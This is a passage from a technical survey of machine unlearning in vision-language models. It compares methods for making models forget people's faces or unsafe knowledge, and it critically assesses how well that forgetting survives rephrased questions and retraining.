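The provider computes F_full once, at the end of fine-tuning, and stores it. To handle a deletion request, the provider then needs only the photographs of the person who made it. This "Fisher" matrix measures the sensitivity of the encoder's output vectors, whereas *MMUnlearner*'s ratio uses the gradient of the loss on answers. For language models, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also turns a limit on changes in retained outputs into a limit on changes in weights.

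The implementation is looser than the derivation. It keeps only the diagonal of F_retain, and to avoid dividing by numbers near zero it adds the average Fisher value to every entry. It also replaces 1/(2λ) with a fixed learning rate, so it never checks the budget ε. The step for a weight with Fisher value F comes to roughly

0.00001 × gradient ÷ (1 + F/average)

Every weight with a below-average Fisher value thus moves at between half and the full ordinary rate, and the formula strongly slows only weights whose values are many times the average. In the two-weight example, the average is 50.5, so the first weight moves about a third as far as the second instead of a hundredth. For a drift of 1.01, forgetting is 0.38, compared with 1.01 for the exact scaled step and 0.20 for the plain one.

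### How much AIM forgets and what it keeps

The table shows scores before and after unlearning. MLLMU-Bench scores are percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice image questions, and ReMem scores are percentages of details the model recalled exactly from a picture.

| Benchmark and model | People to forget | Forgotten people | Retained people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25 | 39.2 → 35.2 | 39.0 → 38.1 | 52.4 → 51.3 |
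| MLLMU-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 | 68.0 → 53.6 | 69.0 → 66.4 | 74.4 → 74.5 |
| MLLMU-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 75 | 70.1 → 66.1 | 68.8 → 66.5 | 74.4 → 74.5 |
| ReMem, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 93.3 → 30.0 | 100 → 76.7 | – |
| ReMem, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3 | 100 → 51.1 | 100 → 72.5 | – |

On MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA answered five fewer questions correctly out of 125, which is within the noise. Qwen, which had learned the profiles much better, forgot more when there were 25 people to forget, but its score dropped only four points when there were 75. The restricted update left nearly everything else intact.

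The results on ReMem are almost the reverse. Recall of the forgotten person's details fell by more than 60 points. On new pictures and reworded questions it fell from 92.9% to 45.2%, so the encoder had not just learned to reject particular photographs. But the model also lost nearly a quarter of its knowledge of the other 19 people. MANU and *MMUnlearner*'s method, which both use retained data, removed slightly more of the forgotten person's details in the same test and kept over 96% of the knowledge about the others. The researchers also adapted RMU to the encoder, adding a term that holds the features of retained images in place. When the task was to forget three people, this version kept 100% of the retained details but left 69.5% of the details it was meant to remove, compared with 51.1% for AIM.

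The unlearned model usually doesn't refuse. A perturbation trained to produce blank text instead of refusals led to similar forgetting, and the researchers conclude that the refusals only give the encoder a consistent direction to move in. When asked about the job of Kenji Tanaka, an invented shift supervisor, the unlearned model answered that Akira Kimura was a cafe server. This is awkward for a deletion request because the model now attributes another person's name and details to the face. Jia and colleagues counted such answers as hallucinations.

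AIM largely preserves ordinary perception. On 10,000 questions from VQA-v2, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.9% after AIM unlearned 5% of the people and to 60.9% after it unlearned 10%. With *MMUnlearner*'s method, it fell to 30.1% and 45.4%, respectively. Qwen3-VL stayed within one percentage point of its starting score of 74.1%. On visible details in the forgotten people's own portraits, AIM scored 82.7%, NPO scored 66.2%, and *MMUnlearner*'s method scored lower than both.

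It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from the Fisher matrix, because the ablations change the losses that define the target but never remove the scaling from the second stage. They do show that the scaling offers little protection by itself. With the scaling still in place, accuracy on celebrities fell from 52.3% to 21.4% when the researchers dropped the penalty on the size of T, and to 19.3% when they applied all the first-stage losses directly to the encoder in a single stage. A small and consistent target seems to matter at least as much as the scaling.

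*AIM* also uses ReMem to test deletion requests that arrive in sequence. After the second round of deletions, recall was 41.7% for the forgotten details and 69.3% for the retained ones. After the third, it was 50.0% and 71.8%, while gradient ascent and NPO fell to almost zero on both.

The researchers note that the facts remain available through text, and they name several other limits. The method needs F_full, so it can't be used on a model unless the provider computed that matrix while the training images were still available. It assumes the retained part of the matrix stays constant, which may not hold over long training or with large steps. The small learning rate may keep the forgetting shallow. The robustness tests cover noise, compression, flipping and blur, but not adaptive attacks.

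Qwen3-VL needed an extra change because it passes features from intermediate encoder layers directly into the backbone, as well as sending the final ones through the projector. AIM has to match its target at each of those layers, or identity information still reaches the backbone. Any encoder-only method has to cover all of these outputs in such a model.

### Pushing a face away from its old representation

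By contrast, the null-space method of Wang and colleagues needs a retain set and uses it to measure which directions are free. It trains the encoder and the projector through LoRA and, unlike their Visual Knowledge Distillation, supervises the projector's output for forgotten images as well as retained ones.

For a forgotten image, let z be the average of the projected vectors in the model under training and z₀ the same average in the starting model. Let sim be cosine similarity divided by a temperature constant. A queue holds the starting model's averages from earlier training steps. The push loss is

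L_push = −log [ Q / (exp(sim(z, z₀)) + Q) ], where Q = sum of exp(sim(z, k)) over the vectors k in the queue

The loss is high when z is more similar to its original value, z₀, than to the vectors in the queue. With one vector in the queue, the loss is 2.13 if z has a similarity of 2 to z₀ and 0 to that vector, and 0.69 if both similarities are 0. The loss can never fall below zero, whereas a loss that simply rewards distance from z₀ has no lower bound, for the same reason that gradient ascent has none.

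Pushing alone gives z no destination, so a pull loss supplies one:

L_pull = 1 − cos(z, p)

where p is the starting model's average over the retained images in the current batch. The forgotten face therefore drifts towards a blend of retained faces. Two further terms hold the projected vectors of retained images near their starting values and train the model on correct answers about them.

### Freezing half of the LoRA update

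The constraint on direction comes from how LoRA multiplies its two matrices. Wang and colleagues follow these steps for each layer before unlearning begins.

1. Run the retained images through the starting model and collect the layer's input vectors x, one for each token.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C, the average of xxᵀ over those vectors.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C. For an eigenvector u of length 1, the eigenvalue is the average of (u·x)², so a small eigenvalue marks a direction that retained images hardly use.
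4. Take the r eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the rows of the LoRA matrix A, and freeze A.

Unlearning then trains only the other matrix, B. The layer computes

y = Wx + BAx

For a retained input, Ax is close to zero, so BAx is too unless B is very large. The average squared length of Ax over the retained vectors equals the sum of the r chosen eigenvalues. In the two-face example, the retained input (1, −1) gives a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 points along (1, 1). With that direction as A, training can change the forgotten face's output by any amount without changing the retained face's output.

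The table shows the percentage of image questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers correctly in the ablation, where the task is to forget 5% of the people in MLLMU-Bench. Each of the three rows that begin with "plus" adds a term to the row above it.

| Version | Forgotten people | Retained people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Push | 26.4 | 31.5 | 40.6 |
| plus pull | 28.3 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
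| plus retained vectors held in place | 29.6 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| plus training on retained answers | 32.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| All losses, A frozen at random directions | 32.4 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| All losses, A frozen at null-space directions | 29.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |

The push loss causes nearly all of the forgetting, and each later loss reduces forgetting somewhat to improve retention. The null-space constraint is the only addition that improved all three columns. Random directions gave no such gain, so the choice of directions matters. But the gain is small, at about three questions on the forgotten people and less than two points on the others. The paper's comparison of the push loss with the simple distance loss is unusable because all six scores for the distance loss are identical to those of gradient difference on the whole model, including text-only scores that cannot change when the backbone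 is frozen.

The advantage over other methods is larger on UMU-Bench. LLaVA's accuracy on retained people fell from 76.3% to 74.4%, while *MMUnlearner*'s method reduced it to 54.4%. The protection was weaker on Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy fell from 71.8% to 63.3% on retained people and from 48.0% to 36.1% on real-world images.

A further test varied which components were trained. Training only the projector left accuracy on forgotten people at 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for training the encoder and projector together, and it retained less. Training the backbone as well lowered accuracy on forgotten people to 28.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on text-only questions about retained people from 37.5% to 34.1%. These results directly support training the encoder and projector together when the goal is to cut only the visual link.

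To test sequential requests, Wang and colleagues split 75 people into five groups of 15 and unlearned one group at a time, keeping A frozen and continuing to train B. Accuracy on retained people and celebrities declined more slowly than with MANU or *MMUnlearner*'s method, and earlier deletions mostly held. However, the test is easier than real use because the retain set contained only the 425 people whom no request ever named. A provider handling the first request would not know who would ask next, so its retain set would include the other 60 people, and A would protect the directions that later deletions need.

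### When forgotten and retained inputs share directions

The protection fails when the forgotten inputs lie in the same directions as the retained ones, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves in one line. The paper's method edits text-only language models by inserting a small matrix after selected feed-forward layers, but the proof holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix.

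Let the columns of H_F be the forgotten input vectors, and let N be the matrix that projects a vector onto the directions retained data hardly use. A permitted update E acts only on those directions, so E = EN. Its effect on the forgotten inputs is then

E H_F = E N H_F

If N H_F = 0, the right-hand side is zero for every E, so no permitted update can change the model's response to the forgotten inputs, regardless of the loss or learning rate.

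In the two-face example, the direction (1, −1) is the only retained input, so the direction (1, 1) is free. If we add a second retained face with the input (1, 0), the two retained inputs span the whole plane, and no update can change the output for the forgotten face without also changing it for a retained one. In LLaVA's encoder, the vectors have 1,024 numbers, while 475 retained portraits supply 273,600 patch vectors. These almost certainly use every direction to some degree, which leaves no exact null space, only directions that retained images use very little.

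Forgotten portraits may well also use those directions very little, since they are the same kind of picture. B then has to grow large to affect them, and any other image that does use the directions will change a great deal. Ko and colleagues found that the Fisher overlap between identity and appearance questions was highest in the encoder and projector. If that overlap is a fair guide, this problem is most likely to occur in the encoder.

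A threshold γ on the eigenvalues balances the update's freedom to change the model against protection of the retained inputs. The same proof shows that the total drift on retained inputs is at most √γ times the size of the update. In a test with the language model Phi-1.5B on invented authors, raising γ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.332 to 0.318 and left retained answers unaffected. Raising it again to 0.1 produced almost no extra forgetting, with an overlap of 0.315, but lowered the overlap with retained answers from 0.923 to 0.908.

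The limit also appears in methods that constrain the weights through gradients. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small update leaves the retained loss unchanged, to first order, exactly when it is perpendicular to the gradients of all the retained examples. The method therefore removes the part of each forgetting update that lies in the span of those gradients. The rest still lowers the forgetting loss, unless the forget gradient lies entirely within that span and nothing is left. The guarantee covers one small step at a time, and the method estimates the span from a small batch of retained examples.

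### What the retain set leaves out

A retain set can reveal only the directions that its examples use, so knowledge that depends on other directions is unprotected. For example, the null-space method's retain set contains no celebrities. When the method unlearned 5% of the people in MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA's accuracy on celebrity pictures was 47.0%, almost unchanged. It was 39.8% at 10% and 33.2% at 15%, while accuracy on the retained people stayed between 45% and 48%. The other methods in the comparison lost about as much accuracy on celebrities.

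More varied examples in the retain set help up to a point. In the tests on Phi-1.5B, the retain set included general text from Wikipedia. A moderate cut in the number of these passages did little harm, but a severe cut lowered both general ability and accuracy on retained authors. Forgetting hardly changed. But every useful addition to the retain set also leaves fewer directions in which the model could forget.

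*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowledge holes", a term from earlier work on text models for lost ability on harmless inputs that resemble the forget set in the model's internal representations. The forget set contained 6,128 unsafe question-answer pairs from SafeEraser. The retain set came from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions very different from the forget set.

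To find the holes, they had GPT-4o strip the harmful content from forget-set answers and keep only the pattern, such as a numbered list of steps or a phrase like "pack tightly into". With a second prompt, GPT-4o built a harmless task around the pattern. One task describes the first steps of making a homemade bath bomb and asks for the rest. The benchmark has 800 of these tasks. GPT-4o also rated the answers from 1 to 10 and counted refusals.

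| Model and method | Harmful requests that succeed (%) | MMVet, a general visual test | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Answer quality on harmless prompts (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, starting model | 65.0 | 23.8 | 1.3 | 7.17 |
| KL minimisation | 60.3 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 2.85 |
| Training on refusals | 5.4 | 23.4 | 32.5 | 3.96 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 25.3 | 2.9 | 1.47 |
| SPAR | 0.0 | 25.4 | 2.2 | 7.07 |
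| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, starting model | 17.0 | 47.3 | 3.5 | 7.19 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 44.3 | 6.9 | 1.19 |
| SPAR | 80.3 | 54.0 | 3.5 | 7.16 |

After unlearning with RMU, LLaVA blocked every harmful request and scored slightly higher than the starting model on MMVet, the two measures most papers would report, but its answers to the harmless prompts were nearly worthless. KL minimisation did similar damage without forgetting much, so the damage is not simply a result of forgetting.

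The experiment provides little evidence about the visual parts of the model, because all the LoRA adapters were in the language backbone and the prompts reuse patterns from text. You et al. suggest that unlearning pictures of weapons might harm recognition of tools or sports equipment, but they leave testing this to future work.

SPAR, their repair, protects directions that they associate with general language patterns. It makes a reference model by fine-tuning the starting model on the retain set. For each forget example, it finds the two dominant directions in the reference model's activations, subtracts most of the component along them from the activations of the model being trained, and applies RMU's forgetting loss to the rest. A second loss trains the model on the same examples with a blank image and with all but about 150 common function words masked out. A third keeps activations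 on the retain set steady.

On LLaVA this restored answer quality almost completely, but only within a narrow range of settings. Cutting the weight on the retain term from 600 to 200 lowered quality to 3.24, while raising it to 1,800 let 66.7% of harmful requests succeed, about the same as before unlearning. When SPAR took the shielded directions from the model under training instead of the fixed reference, 70.8% of harmful requests succeeded. You et al. explain that training can then rotate the harmful content into the shielded directions, where the forgetting loss has no effect.

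On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 80.3% of harmful requests succeeded after the repair, up from 17.0% for the starting model. You et al. suggest that general patterns and specific content may be harder to separate in this model because its activation vectors have 2,048 numbers, compared with LLaVA's 4,096. They also suspect that the reference model's refusals counted as a general pattern, so the shielding applied to them as well. Shielding one direction instead of two lowered the success rate to 43.0%, and shielding none lowered it to 18.7%. They take the 18.7% as a sign that the forgetting still works without the shield, but it is no better than the starting model's 17.0%, and RMU alone had reached zero. The loss on function words apparently cancelled the forgetting even with no direction shielded.

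## What survives rephrased questions and retraining

Almost every forgetting score so far measures a model right after unlearning, on the kind of question the method trained against. But a user can rephrase the question, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. If forgetting lasted longer in one component than in the others, that would be a strong reason to unlearn that component. Lin and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, applying 13 methods to the same model and the same people.

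Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the ten VGGFace2 celebrities from HFRU's face experiment. Each method had to make the model forget Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne but keep naming the other seven. The test used 300 pictures of the forgotten people and 700 of the retained ones. For each picture, the researchers asked for the person's name, asked again in different words, and asked a yes/no question that supplied the name. In a further test, they added a one-sentence hint about the person's profession or public role. They measured general ability as the average score on the public benchmarks MMStar, OCRBench, MMMU and RealWorldQA.

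The table shows percentages for forgotten / retained people. Forgetting is the share of answers that omit the forgotten person's name or, for yes/no questions, are anything other than "yes". Retention is the share that give the right name or "yes".

| Method | Parts trained | Asked for the name | Yes/no question | Asked for the name, with a hint | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 22.7 / 81.1 | 2.0 / 99.1 | 10.3 / 95.0 | 59.9 |
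| Gradient ascent | All | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.1 | 100 / 0.4 | 46.6 |
| NPO | All | 99.7 / 4.7 | 99.7 / 0.1 | 100 / 0.0 | 54.6 |
| RMU | All | 54.0 / 40.6 | 23.3 / 94.3 | 20.7 / 79.9 | 59.4 |
| RAZOR | Encoder | 94.0 / 40.3 | 7.0 / 95.0 | 85.0 / 65.6 | 58.8 |
| HFRU, wrong labels only | Encoder | 99.7 / 90.6 | 91.0 / 74.0 | 99.7 / 96.4 | 60.5 |
| HFRU, both stages | Encoder | 99.7 / 99.1 | 96.0 / 99.4 | 99.7 / 99.9 | 60.5 |
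| MMUnlearner | Selected weights | 100 / 86.9 | 59.0 / 99.3 | 100 / 96.7 | 60.7 |
| SLUG | One layer | 95.7 / 21.3 | 11.3 / 95.0 | 67.3 / 57.9 | 26.3 |

The starting model scores 22.7% on forgetting because it fails to name the person in that share of the pictures. HFRU, which trains the encoder on wrong labels and then on rewards, has the best overall result. MMUnlearner comes close, except on yes/no questions. SLUG's single-layer edit cuts general ability by more than half, although *RAZOR* reported almost no difference between SLUG and its own method on MMBench with LLaVA-1.6.

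### What the yes/no questions measure

Lin and colleagues conclude that methods confined to the encoder do better on yes/no questions than methods that train every weight, but their scores are mixed. HFRU and RAZOR both train the encoder, yet HFRU scores 96.0% on yes/no forgetting and RAZOR scores 7.0%. Gradient ascent and NPO train every weight and score about 100%, though they also stop the model from confirming anyone else's identity.

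Each of these questions supplied the right name, so the correct answer was always "yes". A model that said "yes" to everything would score 0% on forgetting and 100% on retention, close to RAZOR's 7.0% and 95.0%. RAZOR's model may still recognise the three people, or it may just tend to agree. The starting model shows a similar gap, naming about 77% of the people to be forgotten but saying "yes" to 98% of the questions about them. Pairing some pictures with wrong names would distinguish recognition from agreement. HFRU's result is more reliable because no fixed answer could score well on both forgetting and retention.

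The scores also depend on how far training went. Jia and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lin and colleagues', ran gradient ascent earlier on the same model and the same ten people. Yes/no forgetting was 5.3% and general ability was 59.9% in that run, compared with 100% and 46.6% in Lin and colleagues' run. Yes/no forgetting for NPO rose from 1.3% to 99.7%. The general scores for HFRU and SLUG match to two decimals across the two papers, so the team probably reused those models and retrained the others with stronger settings. Training all the weights can therefore look too weak on yes/no questions or far too destructive, depending on the settings.

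### Rewording and hints

Rewording the request for a name changed the results little for HFRU or MMUnlearner. With SLUG, it lowered forgetting from 95.7% to 74.7% and raised retention from 21.3% to 49.0%, so part of the damage was specific to the original wording.

The clearest example of this is the animal experiment by Jia and colleagues. After gradient ascent on the encoder and backbone, the model's descriptions included only 8.1% of the retained categories. When the researchers asked for a detailed caption instead, retention was 73.9%, and forgetting fell from 100% to 17.5%. The training had disrupted the model's response to one instruction but left most of its knowledge of animals in place.

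The hints brought back some of the forgotten names. Forgetting fell from 54.0% to 20.7% for RMU, from 95.7% to 67.3% for SLUG and from 94.0% to 85.0% for RAZOR. It did not change for HFRU or MMUnlearner. Lin and colleagues explain that the hint primes the language model, which then links weak remaining visual features to the right person.

But the hint also helped the starting model, whose rate of failing to name people in the forget set fell from 22.7% to 10.3%. A hint that someone coached football greatly narrows the choice, whatever the picture shows. Giving the same hint with a blank image or another person's face would show how many names the model could produce from the text alone. Without that control, we can't tell whether a recovered name came from surviving visual knowledge or a good guess.

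### Retraining on pictures of the forgotten people

The harder test fine-tuned each unlearned model on pictures of the three forgotten people, using the starting model's answers as training targets. Someone who had those answers would not need to recover them, so the test is best read as an audit of what remains in the weights. There are about 1,200 training pictures, so 1% is about 12. The next table gives forgetting / retention, in percent, when the model has to name the person.

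| Method | No retraining | 1% of the pictures | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.3 | 68.3 / 34.6 | 68.3 / 19.4 |
| NPO | 99.7 / 4.7 | 99.7 / 1.7 | 99.7 / 0.4 | 99.7 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.0 |
| RAZOR | 94.0 / 40.3 | 21.7 / 82.7 | 10.0 / 86.0 | 5.0 / 20.6 | 5.0 / 1.7 |
| HFRU, wrong labels only | 99.7 / 90.6 | 99.0 / 85.0 | 97.0 / 87.6 | 18.0 / 58.4 | 16.0 / 25.4 |
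| HFRU, both stages | 99.7 / 99.1 | 84.3 / 99.9 | 92.0 / 99.4 | 3.3 / 47.0 | 1.3 / 21.9 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 / 86.9 | 99.7 / 85.9 | 100 / 98.0 | 54.7 / 87.9 | 15.7 / 31.9 |
| SLUG | 95.7 / 21.3 | 13.0 / 82.0 | 3.3 / 89.4 | 3.0 / 59.7 | 3.0 / 35.7 |

Retraining on a dozen pictures reversed most of the forgetting from SLUG and RAZOR. It also restored the models' ability to name the seven retained people, none of whom appeared in the retraining data. SLUG's retention rose from 21.3% to 82.0%. Its edit had evidently suppressed the naming of faces in general, and a little retraining on any face restored it.

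HFRU's forgetting lasted longer. It dropped to 84.3% after retraining on 1% of the pictures, rose to 92.0% with 10%, and fell to 3.3% with 25%. More retraining should not make a model forget more, so the rise is probably noise between single runs. On yes/no questions, HFRU's forgetting declined much sooner, from 96.0% to 38.7% with 1% of the pictures, while the version trained only on wrong labels fell from 91.0% to 73.7%. The reward stage made the forgetting cleaner at first but apparently less durable.

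Among the methods that preserved what the model knew about the retained people, MMUnlearner's forgetting lasted longest under retraining. Lin and colleagues write that it degrades significantly only once retraining uses half of the pictures, but their complete results show that forgetting had already fallen to 54.7% with a quarter of them. The method was weaker than these figures suggest, because yes/no forgetting fell from 59.0% to 25.0% after the first dozen pictures.

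The results at 25% and above are weak evidence of what unlearning left behind. HFRU's 3.3% is far below the starting model's 22.7%, so the retrained model named the three people better than the starting model had. By then, retraining on some 300 pictures was probably teaching the model the faces afresh, and retention was falling as a result. Training a model that had never known these people on the same pictures would show how much of the recovery is new learning. At 1%, with about four pictures per person, new learning is a less likely explanation.

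### Collapse that looks like forgetting

NPO's forgetting score is the most durable in the table, staying at 99.7% even when retraining uses half of the pictures. But the retention column shows that the model names almost nobody after NPO, so the high score is not evidence that it forgot the three people in particular.

A model can reach this state by producing gibberish, refusing everything, or giving the same name to every face, and the forgetting score counts all of these as success. Yes/no forgetting has the same flaw, because any reply other than "yes" counts as forgetting. Lin and colleagues note that some yes/no scores rose during retraining because the model could no longer answer such questions. For instance, MMUnlearner's yes/no forgetting rose to 96.3% with 25% of the pictures, but retention on the same questions had fallen to 20.3%.

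General benchmarks may not reveal the collapse either. After unlearning with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, the model kept its multiple-choice and text-reading skills and had a general score of 58.8%, about one point below the starting model's. But it named only 0.9% of the retained people correctly.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found the same problem in text-only models. They used 11 methods to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, then retrained each model and measured the gain in accuracy on the forgotten subjects.

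| Condition after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Barely changed | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed, still working | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

A small recovery can therefore mean that the model never forgot, that it no longer works, or that the knowledge is hard to bring back. To tell these apart, Ataee and Triantafillou compared each weight's squared gradients on ordinary Wikipedia text before and after unlearning. These changed by 11% to 15% in the collapsed models and by at most about 2% in the five that still worked. In a vision-language model, the simplest safeguard is to report retention alongside forgetting at every stage of retraining.

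### Retraining on unrelated pictures

A provider may also fine-tune an unlearned model for an unrelated purpose. To imitate this, Lin and colleagues retrained the models on 200 to 1,000 pictures from PACS, the collection of animals and objects that HFRU's animal experiment used. They conclude that unrelated data harms retention but does not restore the forgotten people. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a text-only study, also found that a few samples related to the forgotten topic brought the knowledge back and that unrelated samples did not.

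The detailed scores mostly support this conclusion. With 1,000 pictures, HFRU's forgetting was 100%, but its retention had fallen from 99.1% to 45.7%. Gradient ascent ended at a retention of 14.29%, or one in seven, as if the model gave every face the same retained person's name.

There were exceptions. After fine-tuning on 200 unrelated pictures, HFRU's yes/no forgetting fell from 96.0% to 47.7%, with retention on those questions at 100%. UNDIAL trains a model towards its own earlier outputs with the forgotten words made less likely. Its model went from naming 2.7% of the retained people to naming 97.1%, while its forgetting dropped from 99.7% to 72.7%. So ordinary fine-tuning can partly undo unlearning without any picture of the forgotten people, at least while the amount of training is small.

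### Whether some people's facts bring back others'

Ko and colleagues ran a different kind of relearning test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had to forget 25 invented people from MLLMU-Bench. They retrained each unlearned model on 10%, 20% or 30% of those people and then asked about the rest. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so any gain had to come from knowledge still in the model or from a better ability to answer such questions. The score is correctness on the forgotten people, which was 84% before unlearning.

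| Method | Score after unlearning | Gain from 10% | Gain from 20% | Gain from 30% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40 | +8.0 | +20.8 | +30.4 | +19.7 |
| NPO | 60 | +4.3 | +10.0 | +11.8 | +8.7 |
| Gradient difference | 54 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +7.8 | +4.7 |
| KL minimisation | 72 | −1.0 | +5.0 | +7.8 | +4.3 |
| PAVA | 36 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |

A text-only paper, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), warns that such gains are hard to compare when methods start from different levels of forgetting. For example, KL minimisation had removed only 12 points, so its gain of 7.8 points restored about two-thirds of what it had removed, if the people in the test were typical of all 25. Gradient ascent had removed 44 points and regained about 69% of them in the strongest test, while PAVA had removed 48 and regained about 6%. Because these two methods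 started only four points apart, the difference between them is hard to explain by their starting levels.

Ko and colleagues suggest that when a method destroys a model's ability to answer, the model seems at first to have forgotten the facts, but they reappear once retraining repairs that ability. This fits their results on LLaVA, where gradient ascent lowered relevance, but not on Qwen, where relevance stayed at 98%. Qwen probably still had the facts in its weights but had learned to give wrong answers.

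When 30% of the people are used for retraining, the test has only about 35 questions, so a single answer changes the score by nearly three points, which is PAVA's whole gain. Ko and colleagues also acknowledge that the test does not certify removal and that stronger attacks have yet to be tried.

This experiment can't compare components either, because all five methods train only the backbone. PAVA trains seven MLP layers, while the others train adapters in every layer. The results do suggest that a narrow edit to well-chosen layers can last longer than a broad one.

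### The component and the method

In tests of lasting forgetting, methods that target the same component differ as much as methods that target different components. Among encoder methods, retraining on a dozen pictures reduced RAZOR's forgetting to 21.7% and HFRU's to 84.3%. Among methods that select weights, the same retraining left forgetting at 13.0% for SLUG and 99.7% for MMUnlearner. For methods that target the backbone, the model regained 30.4 points after gradient ascent and 2.9 after PAVA in the strongest test by Ko and colleagues.

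Changing even one part of the loss can matter this much. HFRU's reward includes a penalty for mentioning a forgotten person. When Jia and colleagues removed that penalty and still trained only the encoder, yes/no forgetting fell from 96.3% to 51.0%.

Rankings also change from one test to another. MMUnlearner was the most durable method that still worked in Lin and colleagues' tests. But in Wang and colleagues' relearning test on MLLMU-Bench, it regained far more of the forgotten knowledge than their own method, which trains the encoder and projector.

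The strongest evidence for the encoder is still the HFRU ablation, in which also training the backbone weakened yes/no forgetting. That ablation did not include retraining, so it is evidence about rephrased questions but not about durability. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, every encoder method also has its own loss, so the effect of the component can't be separated from the effect of the loss.

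Other features of that comparison favour HFRU, which the same team designed. Its first stage ran for 20 epochs on this model and these faces, compared with two in the team's other HFRU experiments, because shorter training had not made the model forget them. Lin and colleagues simplified some details of the methods to keep the comparison uniform, which they say may slightly affect the scores. The results cover three forgotten people and one model of 3 billion weights. Testing on 300 pictures reduces the noise within each person's results, but it cannot show whether a fourth person would be harder to forget.

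Copying the original weights back also undoes an edit, and here the choice of component does matter. HFRU changed only the vision module of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so copying that module from the public release restores the starting model exactly, just as putting back an old projector undoes a projector edit. The risk is most serious for a provider that joins a public encoder to its own private backbone and later releases the unlearned model, because anyone could restore the original encoder without access to the provider's earlier model. If the provider had edited the backbone instead, there would be no public copy to restore.

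A fair test of durability would train the encoder, the projector and selected backbone layers in separate runs with the same loss, stop each run at the same level of forgetting and retention, and retrain all three resulting models on the same dozen pictures. It would also retrain a model with no earlier training on those people, to measure how much a model learns from the pictures alone.
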